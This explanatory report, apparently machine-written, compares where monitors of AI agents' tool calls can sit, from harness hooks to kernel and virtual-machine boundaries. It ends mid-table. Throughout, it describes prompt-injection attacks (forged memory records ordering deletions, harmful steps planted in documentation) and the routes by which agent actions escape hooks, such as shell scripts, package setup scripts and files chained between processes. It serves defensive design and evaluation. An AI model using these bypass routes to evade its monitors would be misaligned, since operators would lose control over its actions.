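# Monitors Inside the Agent Harness and Monitors Outside It: Where to Check an AI Agent's Tool Calls

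## What is a reference monitor, and where can one sit on the path of a tool call?

A reference monitor is a component that checks every security-relevant action of a program before it takes effect and can block it. The idea comes from studies of shared military computers in the early 1970s. Engineers now apply it to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. An agent's monitor can be part of that software or sit outside it, in a network proxy, in the operating system, or at the edge of a virtual machine. Its position largely determines what it can observe and block, and how hard it is for a misbehaving agent to bypass.

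### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. In each round, the model's output determines the next steps (Steinder and Franke 2026, *Towards an Agent Operating System*). The software around the model is called the harness. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls the model outputs and returns the results. Its parts include tools, memory, sandboxes, permission boundaries and the execution loop (Fu, Wei and colleagues 2026, *Code as Agent Harness*). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents built this way.

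A tool call is a structured request from the model that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. It has no effect until the harness reads it and acts on it. Some tools are functions inside the harness. Others run elsewhere, and harnesses reach many of these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP tool call is a short message. One example contains the method (a tool call), the tool (a search) and a single argument, the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Since the July 2026 version of MCP, each request is self-contained and includes the client's identity, so a program between the harness and the tool can read one call without having seen earlier ones. If the program's rules depend on earlier calls, it has to keep its own record of them.

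The operating system runs the harness as a process. Each process has its own address space, a range of memory that the processor's memory protection normally prevents other processes from reading or writing. To use the disk or the network, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Steinder and Franke describe the system call as the only legal crossing between programs and kernel. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper point out in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* that each crossing forces a transfer of control, which lets the kernel run a check.

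### Anderson's three requirements

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view of what that would take. The panel worried most about what it called the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who could write programs to subvert the operating system. Restricting access to the computer doesn't stop such a user, so the panel proposed checking every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what its user may do. The list can be pictured as a matrix, with users and programs in the rows, the things they might access in the columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

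The study set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a mechanism that somebody can alter guarantees nothing.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

Writers today usually call the first two requirements tamper resistance and complete mediation. The requirement that the monitor be small survives in the idea of a trusted computing base, meaning all the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

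A reference monitor must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, Anderson argues, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small. The study applied this reasoning to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not cover everything. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too much to verify, and successful break-ins had already shown that it could not protect itself. Likewise, anyone who relies on a check inside an agent harness also relies on a good deal of the harness.

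With an agent, the model takes the place of the malicious user. The usual worry is prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read. The model does not reliably tell these instructions from its user's, and it acts with the user's authority. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that an agent may be fully adversarial, and restates Anderson's requirements for a monitor that must work even then.

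### From the model's output to an effect

Suppose the model generates a tool call to run a project's test script in the shell. The harness parses the call, looks up the tool and prepares to run it. At this point the harness's own code can check the call, while it still has access to the conversation, the user's task and the earlier steps.

Many harnesses also let users add a check here. A hook is a check that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks of this kind in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI, and all four hold the tool call until the hook returns a verdict.

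The rest of the path depends on the tool. A call to an MCP tool leaves the harness as a message. A tool gateway, which is a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, can allow, refuse or alter that message. The tool server can check the call again, and so can the service behind it that manages the data. These last two have access to the resource itself, so they can check, for instance, whether an order exists and what it cost.

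For the test script, the harness starts a new process, and the script then works through system calls, which go through the kernel but not through any gateway. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) gives the example of kernel rules that allow a tool's process to connect to only one network address. A monitor can also sit further out, at the boundary of a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. In *Kairos*, the whole agent runs inside a virtual machine and the monitor runs on the host outside. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts that the agent wrote all reach this monitor in the same form, as operations on files or the network.

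Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, map six placements for a check. Their map, with hooks and the virtual machine boundary worked in, looks roughly like this:

| Placement | What a check there can see | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Task, earlier steps, tool name, arguments | Actions that bypass the harness's own dispatch |
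| Hook | Tool name, arguments, whatever else the harness hands over | Calls for which the harness fires no hook |
| Tool gateway | Calls on their way to tool servers | Local tools; often the task |
| Tool server or service | The resource and the operation on it | On whose behalf, and why, the agent is acting |
| Kernel | Files, connections, processes | The purpose of an action |
| Virtual machine boundary | File and network traffic that leaves the machine | Which tool or script caused it |

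Surapani and colleagues conclude from their map that a check near the resource has a stronger boundary and more authority than one near the model, but much less context. This is their judgement from reviewing 89 sources, not a measurement, though *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) likewise sorts enforcement systems by the operations they observe, the context they have and the effects they can prevent.

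Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a monitor observes and what the action means for the task. A kernel can block the deletion of a directory, but it cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent. A hook has a different limitation, because it receives the command that starts the test script, and that command may reveal very little about what the script will do.

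### Three meanings of "outside"

Authors often describe a monitor as outside the agent, but they do not all mean the same thing. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its system's hooks as outside the coding agent in the sense that they can be installed without modifying it. The hooks still depend on the events and hook points that the agent's harness supplies. It helps to ask separately whether a check is outside the prompt, outside the process and outside the agent's reach.

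A rule in the prompt, such as "never delete files", is only a request to the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the rule arrives in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, and that text can override it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested a related conflict by giving an agent two stored memory records, one with an instruction to preserve files and a forged one that claimed high authority and ordered their deletion. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro called the deletion tool in 100% of trials, compared with 0%, 36% and 62% in the baseline condition. The system prompt did not prohibit deletion, so these trials show models resolving a conflict badly, not breaking an explicit ban. Across 50 varied prompts and 29 model endpoints, the average failure rate was 1.21% by the counting rule Leong fixed in advance and 12.9%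 by a broader rule chosen afterwards. Because the failure rate varies so much with the wording of the attack, this kind of safeguard is a poor basis for a guarantee.

Ordinary code, even inside the harness, avoids this problem because text in the prompt cannot rewrite an if-statement. But that protection does not give the code a way to determine what the user wants. Leong also built a monitor outside the model. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 sandbox trials the agents removed no file beyond the scope of their permissions. However, in 31 of 42 trials, an agent with a valid permission was induced to delete files within that permission's scope.

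Being outside the process is a stronger condition. The check must run in a different address space from the harness, so a fault in the harness cannot corrupt the check's memory. The separation adds delay, which was part of the original case for building monitors into programs. But a separate process does not make a monitor independent of the harness. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a Claude Code hook can be a shell command, which gets a short-lived process, or a request to a web address, which may belong to a remote policy server. Plugins can also register functions that run within Claude Code's own process. In every case, Claude Code has to fire the hook. If it does not, even a well-secured policy server receives no request to check the tool call.

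With an in-process monitor, also called an inlined monitor, the monitored program's own code invokes the checks, even if the checking code runs in another process. With an external monitor, the action itself must pass through a separate process, kernel or machine. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes the company's own hook before a tool call as a guardrail, not a complete enforcement boundary, because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool.

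*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) gives a useful definition of what it means for a monitor to be outside the agent's reach. On the path that the monitor covers, the agent must be unable to read, modify, select, forge or bypass the policy state directly. A monitor that runs in its own process can still fail this test, for example if it takes its rules from a file that the agent's shell can edit. A monitor can also pass the test and leave other paths open, because the definition applies only to the path it covers. Hempel and colleagues put their monitor out of reach by running it on the host, but they assume that the agent stays inside the virtual machine and do not consider escapes.

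### Deciding and enforcing

Distinguishing the component that decides from the component that enforces the decision clears up much of the confusion about "outside". Access-control engineers call them the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the enforcement point intercepts a tool call and passes it to the decision point, which checks it against the rules and the record of earlier calls. The decision point can decide to permit the call, deny it, ask a person for approval, or change it, for example by cleaning up an argument. The enforcement point then carries out the decision and logs the outcome.

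In an example documented by Anthropic, a small script decides whether to block a tool call, and Claude Code enforces the decision. The model asks to run a shell command that deletes a folder. Claude Code sends the tool's name and the command to the script as structured text. The script recognises the command as destructive and prints the verdict "deny" with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the script had printed nothing, the call would have gone through the normal permission procedure, because printing nothing does not count as approval.

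Traditional network security puts the enforcement point between a user and a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts an architecture from the US standards agency NIST, moves it between the agent and its actions, so that an operator can stop an agent with lawful access to data from placing an order or transferring money. *Mandato* (2026) keeps the enforcement point minimal and puts the more complicated reasoning elsewhere. Its enforcement point fails closed, meaning that it refuses all actions when it cannot get a verdict.

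Complete mediation, one of Anderson's requirements, is a property of the enforcement point. Moving the decision to a remote server may protect the rules from tampering, but it does not increase the range of actions that the enforcement point intercepts. *aiAuthZ* (2026) argues for this move because defences inside the agent's process share a trust domain with the attacker's influence. *Kairos* uses nearly the opposite arrangement, in which enforcement is part of the trusted computing base and a language model decides the cases that the written policy leaves open. Because that model reads untrusted text and an attacker may fool it, *Kairos* keeps it out of the trusted base and limits its authority to those cases.

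### Traces and safety properties

A monitor can only apply rules about things it observes, so it is worth being exact about what it observes. Hempel and colleagues write a single event as

e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)

where ch is the channel (file, network or control), dir the direction, op the operation, obj the file or destination, and v the content. The events in order of time make up a trace, σ = e₁e₂…eₙ. Monitors in other places record other events. At a hook they are tool calls with their arguments, in the kernel they are system calls, and one run of a test script may be a single event in the hook's trace and thousands in the kernel's.

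Which rules can a monitor enforce if all it can do is watch a trace and halt the program? Schneider and colleagues begin from what such a monitor lacks. It cannot see the future, and it cannot see what the program would have done under other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation becomes definite at some finite point. Rules of this kind are safety properties. Let Ψ be the set of all possible executions, finite and infinite, and Γ the set of executions that the rule allows. Write σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ, and σ[..i]τ for those steps followed by some continuation τ. Then Γ is a safety property if and only if, for every execution σ,

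σ ∉ Γ ⇒ (∃i : (∀τ ∈ Ψ : σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ))

This means that if an execution breaks the rule, it does so by some step i, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation.

Access control fits the definition, since a forbidden operation stays forbidden whatever follows. An availability guarantee, such as a rule that nobody waits forever for a resource, does not fit, because no finite trace can violate it while the resource might still arrive at the next step. Information flow does not fit either, because whether a secret has influenced a message depends partly on what the message would have contained had the secret been different, which cannot be determined from a single trace.

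Two further results from Schneider and colleagues are useful for agents. First, two monitors in tandem enforce both of their rules. Second, a monitor can't violate a safety property by being too strict. A monitor that refuses everything satisfies every such property, so a figure for blocked attacks means little without a figure for the legitimate work that still gets done.

### A shop's support agent

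For example, an online shop might use an agent for customer support. The agent has a shell, a file tool and a refund tool, which it reaches through MCP. The shop sets two rules.

- Rule A: the agent may issue a refund only if the amount is under $500.
- Rule B: once the agent has read customers.csv, the file of customer records, it may send nothing to an outside host.

Rule B is a history-dependent policy, meaning that its verdict on an action depends on earlier actions. The shop is concerned that customer data might leak, but that is a question of information flow, which a monitor cannot settle from one trace. Rule B therefore bans all sending after the read. This ban is a safety property, but it also forbids messages that contain no customer data.

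## What does a monitor gain by sitting inside the program it watches?

The shop has to decide whether to put its two rules inside the agent's own software. Schneider and colleagues argued for this approach in ordinary programs in 2001, starting with the problems of enforcing rules in the operating system's kernel. When engineers built the first reference monitors, the kernel was small, and users mostly shared resources it provided, such as files. By 2001 neither was true. Windows 2000 had millions of lines of code, and much of its graphics code ran in the kernel's address space to make drawing faster. Kernels also treated nearly all the code on a machine as one user with one set of permissions.

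The Melissa and Love Bug viruses spread through this gap. A script arrived in an email, the mail program ran it when the recipient opened the message, and the script mailed copies of itself to people in the address book. The script ran with all the recipient's privileges, and the kernel had no opportunity to block it. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email is in much the same position as that mail program.

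### The case for merging the monitor into the program

A separate address space protects a monitor from the program, but the processor has to switch context whenever control passes to the monitor, and it has to copy data across. The separation also limits the possible policies, because a policy can only mention events that cause the monitor to run. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, call this the expressiveness cost. Their example is a web browser that wants to control how helper applications use its resources. If that use involves no system calls, a kernel monitor never gets control. According to Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, the operating system's vocabulary is so coarse that a policy written in it often only approximates what its author wanted.

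The alternative is to add the monitor's code to the program itself. Schneider and colleagues describe three parts of such an inlined monitor:

- Security events are the operations that the monitor has to check.
- Security state is what the monitor stores about earlier events.
- Security updates are pieces of code that run when an event occurs. They change the state, and they can block the operation.

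A trusted program called a rewriter adds these parts when the application loads. An engineer can enforce two policies by running the application through the rewriter twice.

SASI, a prototype from Cornell University, worked this way. One of its example policies, which is close to Rule B, forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. In the version for Java, the security events are calls to Java's methods for reading files and writing to network sockets. The added code keeps its state in a single variable, which it sets just before each read. Just before each send, it tests the variable and halts the program if a read has occurred. The rewriter leaves out checks that it can show are irrelevant. When Erlingsson and Schneider used SASI to reproduce the checks of Java 1.1's built-in security manager, they found no statistical difference in overhead between the two.

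They also built a version for x86, the instruction set of Intel processors. Both versions could check every instruction, but policies were much easier to write for Java. Java bytecode, the code that Java's virtual machine runs, still contains the names of classes and methods and the types of their arguments. x86 code contains almost none of this. It doesn't even represent functions explicitly, so a policy author who wants to restrict a function call has to search for instruction sequences that look like one, which in effect means putting a disassembler inside the policy.

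So a monitor can sit inside the program and still have a semantic gap, as the x86 monitor did even though it observed everything the processor did. Rewriting the source code would have closed the gap but added the compiler to the trusted computing base. Schneider and colleagues recommend a compromise, which is to use low-level code with easily checked annotations that expose the application's concepts.

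A tool call looks a lot like such an annotation, since it names an operation and its arguments. But Java's virtual machine verifies the types in bytecode before running it, while a harness has no similar way to verify that a shell command does only what its text suggests. This difference matters a great deal for a shell, though hardly at all for a refund tool with an amount field.

Erlingsson and Schneider did not think either prototype could become a practical tool. One reason was that their policy language represented a program's whole history as a single unstructured state, which made it awkward, for example, to require that a program use the same text string in several operations. Monitors for agents need this sort of memory, for instance to require that an email go to the address that an earlier lookup returned.

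### Traces that look alike

These observations have a simple mathematical core. As before, let Γ be the set of executions that a rule allows. Let σ and σ′ be two complete records of what has happened, each ending in an action that awaits a verdict, and let O(σ) be the part of σ that the monitor observes. The verdict can depend only on that part, so it is some function V of O(σ). Therefore

O(σ) = O(σ′) ⇒ V(O(σ)) = V(O(σ′))

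If Γ contains σ but not σ′, the monitor either blocks legitimate work or lets a violation through. Even a more capable monitor, such as a language model in place of V, has no basis for treating the two situations differently, though it may better estimate which is more common.

Control engineers worked out the same limit for machines with too few sensors. A supervisor, their counterpart of a monitor, Lima (2002), in *Supervisory Control*, notes, issues the same control action after any two event sequences that it cannot distinguish. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call such sequences "lookalike" and give the exact condition. Let L(G) be everything the machine can do, K̄ the behaviour that the engineer wants to permit, and P(s) the sequence s with the unobservable events deleted. The main requirement is that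 for any s and s′ in K̄ with P(s) = P(s′), and any next event e,

se ∈ K̄ and s′e ∈ L(G) ⇒ s′e ∈ K̄

In words, if e is acceptable after s, it must also be acceptable after every lookalike of s where it can occur. This property is called observability. A supervisor can permit exactly the desired behaviour without getting stuck if and only if that behaviour is observable and controllable. Controllable means, roughly, that the supervisor can prevent whatever it needs to prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can stop from actions it can only observe.

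A monitor that keeps no record of an event is as limited as one that never observed it. *Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring* (Ligatti, 2006) describes Philip Fong's proof that monitors with strictly more memory can enforce strictly more properties. A hook that keeps no record between tool calls can enforce Rule A, which concerns one refund at a time, but not Rule B, because it cannot distinguish one history from another.

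### Rules A and B in the harness

To apply Rule A, the shop's monitor has to distinguish a refund of $480 from one of $620. A monitor in the harness can do this easily because the amount is an argument of the call. A kernel monitor observes a message to the same server in both cases, and it can't read the amount if the connection is encrypted. A tool gateway can also read the amount, since the refund tool is an MCP tool. Rule A is therefore a reason to check tool calls, but not specifically to check them in the harness.

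Rule B is more complicated. If the agent opens customers.csv with the file tool, the path is in the call, so the harness can set a flag and refuse later calls that would send something out. It can also distinguish this session from one where the agent only read a list of products. But if the agent runs a script, the call names only the script and may be identical whether the script opens customers.csv or the product list. When the calls are identical, a monitor that sees only tool calls has to let both sessions send or stop both. The file that the script opens is visible from the kernel. What is visible in the tool calls can't be worked out from what is visible in the kernel, or the reverse, so neither position is simply better informed.

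The shop might also want to loosen Rule B so that an agent that has read the customer file can still send messages that contain no customer data. The monitor would then have to trace where a message's content came from. Hempel and colleagues, whose monitor sits at the edge of a virtual machine, concede that it cannot trace a value that the agent deliberately encodes, and they assume for this part of their defence that the agent doesn't do so. Moving the monitor into the harness doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the model can still read a file and write its contents out in new words. However, the harness can also change how the model handles data.

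### What information a harness has

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code hook receives the session's identifier and the current directory with every tool call, along with the tool's name and arguments. If a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent has started) made the call, the hook also receives the sub-agent's identifier and type. The shop could use this to let only its refunds sub-agent issue refunds. MCP tools have names that include their server, and an identifier links each call to its result. Another hook event fires when the user submits a prompt, so a monitor can record the request and compare later calls with it.

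Claude Code also has a classifier that judges permissions in its automatic mode. An application can attach a short note to a tool's result for this classifier, and if the note relays something the user said, the classifier may treat it as evidence of the user's intent. Anthropic allows this because the code that writes the note runs in the application's own process. To a monitor outside the harness, the same note would be text of uncertain origin.

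Some information is available only if somebody builds a record of it. The input to a hook doesn't list which earlier results went into an argument, or which of a person's approvals the agent has already used. A monitor can get this information only by tracking every call and result. That usually means changing the harness, which Hempel and colleagues count as a serious drawback. Requiring such changes rules out closed-source agents, and engineers have to establish the guarantee again whenever the agent changes.

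### Agenra, a monitor that keeps accounts

In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) show how much a monitor can do with such records. Agenra is a policy language with a monitor whose core they wrote in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove properties of their code. Their main example is an agent that has to take the public fields from a private report, look up Alice's address and send her those fields once. An attacker may plant instructions for the agent to send the raw report, use a different address or send a second time.

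The agent refers to each tool result by a handle, which is a name for a stored value that cannot change. When the agent proposes to send body s to recipient a, Agenra looks up the values behind both names. The agent therefore can't present the public summary for checking and then send the private report. Each value has a label, such as Public or Confidential, and a value made from several others gets the most sensitive of their labels. Only tools that the application has declared trustworthy for this purpose can lower a value's sensitivity. In this example, that tool is Sanitize, which picks out the public fields.

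Before the agent starts, the application fixes the rules, including which directory lookup may supply Alice's address. For a proposed send, the monitor then checks, in this order:

1. whether this agent may use the tool, and whether both the user's permissions and the application's own ceiling still have an unused send to this exact address;
2. whether data with this label may go to this destination;
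3. whether any required step is still missing, in which case the call has to wait;
4. whether the body came from Sanitize;
5. whether any further rules about approved values and earlier calls hold.

If the call passes, the monitor deducts one send from each list before the mail tool runs. It doesn't restore the send if the tool fails, because a failed call may still have had an effect. The application can also require a person's approval for the exact call. Each approval works once, for particular stored values, so the agent needs a new approval if it edits the summary or even recomputes an identical one.

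When permissions can be used up, broadening one can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete A and B once each. The first permission in its list covers B and the second covers A, so the agent can delete A and then B. A developer then extends the first permission to cover either object. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the extended permission and leaves none for B. The agent can, however, now delete A twice.

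Choosing permissions more cleverly doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the agent has two single-use permissions, one for A or B and the other for A or C. Together they allow a task that needs A and then B, or one that needs A and then C. But when the agent asks for A, the monitor has to use up one of the permissions. If it uses the first, the agent can't do B afterward, and if it uses the second, the agent can't do C. The monitor again can't tell the two tasks apart, this time because they differ only in what comes after A.

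Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore built a checker for revisions. Let Adm(P, A) be the call sequences that the monitor admits when P is the user's permission list and A the application's. A revision to P′ and A′ preserves existing work if

Adm(P, A) ⊆ Adm(P′, A′)

The checker looks for a proof that the new lists can match every successful charge under the old ones, however long the sequence of charges. On 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote these revisions, so the result doesn't show how often the checker would succeed on changes developers make in practice. It did certify one real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised a quota of free messages from five to ten.

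A change that preserves existing work can still be unsafe. For example, raising the number of sends in the report task from one to two passes the checker because no existing task fails, but it allows a second approved send. To find problems like this, Agenra can search all sequences of calls up to a given length in a model of the application. With six tools, searching sequences of up to six events took less than a second, but searching up to eight took about two and a half minutes, so the method is limited to small tasks.

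The trials with live agents are less impressive than the proofs. The researchers compared Agenra with no guard and with a simple guard handwritten for the task. Under fixed attacks, an unguarded Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Both guards reduced this to zero, but blocking the bad call did not help the agents finish their tasks. Both models completed every task when they were not attacked. Under attack, Qwen completed only 5 of 20 and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without a guard. In GitHub tasks with three configurations of Claude, the attacks failed even without a guard, so those runs do not show whether a guard helps.

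The same trials exposed a gap in the policy, which at that stage required the email's body to be Public but did not require it to come from Sanitize. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, this policy admitted five sends of public text from the wrong source, while the handwritten guard admitted none. The harness already had the information needed to stop the five sends, but no rule used it. Adding a rule about the body's origin stopped all five and still allowed all six legitimate orders of work. Sanitize could still be run on text from the attacker unless another rule restricted its input.

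### What coding projects ask of their agents

Agenra's example needs a lot of context, but it was carefully chosen and may not be typical. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence from the CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md instruction files that developers write for coding agents. The researchers collected 84 of these files from 64 popular software projects in May 2026 and split them into 2,116 statements. About 64% of the statements (1,361) were policies that require, forbid or put conditions on something the agent does, and the rest were descriptions. The researchers then sorted the policies by what a check would have to observe.

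| What a check has to observe | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The content of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| One event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

The last three groups make up 83% of the policies, and Zheng and colleagues call them system-observable. Most of these policies are still too vague for an outside monitor to enforce as written. Only 26.4% are self-contained, meaning the text names every command, path and pattern a check needs. Another 64.2% depend on facts about the project, such as which command runs the full test suite. The remaining 9.4% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update. Policies about several events need such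 context most often, in 95% of cases.

The figures are even less favourable for a kernel monitor. Zheng and colleagues consider policies about one or several events enforceable in the operating system. These make up about 45% of the total, or roughly 610 policies. Their percentages imply that only about 80 of these are self-contained, so a fixed list of kernel rules written without looking at the project would cover around one in eight of the 610.

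Policies about file content are easier to check where the content is visible. The harness has the content when the agent writes through a file tool, and so does a monitor like that of Hempel and colleagues, whose events include the data written. A tool gateway is a poor place to check most of the listed policies, because coding agents usually edit files, run tests and commit code with local tools. File and network events are of little use for the 17% of policies that concern only reasoning, communication or style, so a check on those has to read what the model writes.

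The numbers call for some caution because a pipeline of language models assigned the labels, and people reviewed a sample of 100. The categories also involve judgement. One published example, very close to Rule B, prohibits data read from the file .env from reaching the network. Zheng and colleagues classify it as needing project context, although it names the file. The study also counts every statement equally, so a preference about variable declarations counts as much as a ban on deleting data.

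A monitor outside the harness can also get the context it needs, which weakens the case for putting one inside. Somebody can look up a project's test command once and write it into a rule that a monitor anywhere on the path can use. Only the 9.4% that depend on the current task need information that changes from one request to the next, and the harness can pass that information to an outside monitor too. In ActPlane itself, the agent supplies the context and the kernel enforces the rule.

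## Which actions never reach a check inside the harness?

The context available in a harness is useful only for actions that pass through it. A hook can check a shell command before it runs, but the process the command starts can then take actions that bypass the harness.

### One approved command, many actions

When an agent runs a command to install a software package, the hook receives one line of text. The package manager then contacts a registry, downloads files and may run a setup script supplied by the package's author, which can start more programs or open more connections. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an attack that uses this pattern in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. The agent installed the packages its task required, and the installation sent data to a server the researchers controlled, without the agent having to make a tool call that named the server.

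An agent can spread an action over two calls by writing a script in one and running it in another. A monitor that keeps a record of earlier calls could read the script before letting it run. But what the script does may depend on other files or network replies that it reads only while running. Lecturers at UT Austin teach that tool-level rules govern tool calls and not the processes those calls start. They describe patterns that block certain command strings as "guardrails against accidents".

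This is a problem for complete mediation. Let R be all the security-relevant actions that an agent can bring about, and H the actions that the harness checks before they take effect. Complete mediation means

R ⊆ H

The harness's code largely determines H. R depends on the tools that the operator has enabled, the programs on the machine and the networks it can reach. A change to a project's build script can enlarge R without any change to the harness. Hempel and colleagues therefore argue that, for a monitor at this level, complete mediation is an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the mechanism. The assumption is that no tool can start something that acts on its own, which is false if the agent has an unrestricted shell.

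### How Rule B fails

Suppose the shop's agent runs a script that prepares a weekly sales summary. The script opens customers.csv, counts the orders by region and uploads the result to an outside analytics service. Rule B forbids this, but the read and the upload both happen inside one shell command, so the hook never sets its flag for customers.csv and has no later call to refuse. This can happen without an attack, though an attacker could use the same gap.

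The data can also travel through a second file. The script saves its summary to disk, and an hour later the agent opens the summary with the file tool and emails it to a supplier. The hook checks both later calls, but neither mentions customers.csv. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, staged a chain of processes linked through a file and found that the application's own trace did not contain it. Their kernel tracker reconstructed the chain. It passed a mark from each process to its children and to the files it wrote, and from those files to any process that read them. The tracker records such chains but does not block them.

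A hook could treat every shell command as a possible read of customers.csv and refuse all outside messages afterwards, but it would still miss a script that reads the file and uploads it in a single command. To stop that script, the hook has to refuse the shell command.

### Which tools and processes the documentation exempts

Some tool calls also escape harness-level checks. OpenAI documents several gaps in the hook that Codex runs before a tool call. The hook covers file edits, MCP tools and simple shell calls, but it does not intercept web searches and catches only some of the shell calls made through a newer mechanism.

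The Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, has a similar gap. Developers can attach a check, called a tool guardrail, to a function they have written as a tool. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, these checks do not cover hosted tools, which run on the provider's servers, or the library's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. Some of the most powerful tools therefore go unchecked unless the developer adds another control. A separate guardrail on the user's input runs alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used tools by the time this guardrail rejects the input. In its guide to approvals, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

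Claude Code's hooks cover more. Anthropic states that they run for every tool except one that ends the conversation. The remaining gap is mostly in what processes do after a call, and Anthropic documents this gap. For example, a rule that denies access to a file applies to the built-in file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself.

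| Check | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Codex hook before a tool call | Simple shell calls, file edits, MCP tools | Web search, some shell calls, other tools |
| Agents SDK tool guardrail | Functions that the developer attached it to | Hosted tools; built-in computer, shell and patch tools |
| Claude Code hook before a tool call | Every tool except one | What a process does once it is running |
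| Claude Code file rule | File tools, recognised file commands | Scripts that open files themselves |
| Claude Code sandbox | Shell commands and all their child processes | Built-in file tools |

The sandbox in the last row comes with the harness, but in this report's terms it is an external monitor. The harness switches it on, the operating system enforces its limits on files, and a proxy outside it controls network access. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the limits apply to every program that a shell command starts. The file tools run outside the sandbox and depend on the harness's permission rules, so an operator needs both the sandbox and the rules.

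A sandbox doesn't implement Rule B either. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole disk, write only in the working directory, and connect only to approved domains. The shop's script could still read customers.csv. The sandbox would allow the upload if the analytics service is on the approved list and block it otherwise, whether or not the script had read the file.

### Rules about text

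Developers often try to close the shell gap with lists of allowed or forbidden commands. Claude Code, for example, splits a compound command into its parts, ignores certain harmless prefixes such as a time limit, and applies a deny rule even to a command nested inside another. But Anthropic warns that a rule matches the form in which the model usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program. An agent may still start a forbidden program in another way or through a permitted program. The company recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is written.

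### Forty harnesses and ten mechanisms

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* is the broadest test so far of whether such settings work. Zhu and colleagues first surveyed 40 coding harnesses, 27 of them open-source, for ten security mechanisms:

- automatic approval of actions, which removes a protection
- network isolation
- command allowlists
- command denylists
- permissions for MCP tools
- filters for prompt injection
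- path restriction, which limits the files an agent may read or write
- read-only mode
- audit logs
- project trust, which decides whether to load a project's own settings and instructions

Three language models and two researchers used source code and official documentation to rate each of the 400 pairings of a harness with a mechanism. A rating was final if at least three of the five raters agreed. Human reviewers settled the 18 pairings without a majority.

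They confirmed an implementation in 205 cells and its absence in 83. The other 112 stayed unresolved, including 69 of the 130 cells for closed-source products. Of the 205 implementations, 109 are opt-in, so a user who never opens the settings does not have them. But 26 of those 109 are automatic approval, which is safer off. Excluding it, 83 of the remaining 175 implementations are opt-in, or nearly half.

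The researchers then tested nine of the mechanisms, all except audit logs, on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They wrote or adapted 23 coding tasks in which the user's instructions were legitimate, but they planted harmful steps that looked like part of the work in surrounding material such as documentation, configuration files or tool descriptions. In one task, the user asks the agent to repair a job scheduler whose maintenance notes describe emptying the job queue as a necessary step. The team ran 2,500 trials, ten for each combination of task, harness and setting, and changed one mechanism at a time.

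After each trial, small programs called oracles inspected files, databases and server records. Some checked parts of the legitimate task, and others checked whether a particular harmful effect had occurred. The percentages below are shares of these checks and include only harnesses tested with the mechanism both off and on.

| Mechanism | Harnesses | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
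|---|---|---|---|
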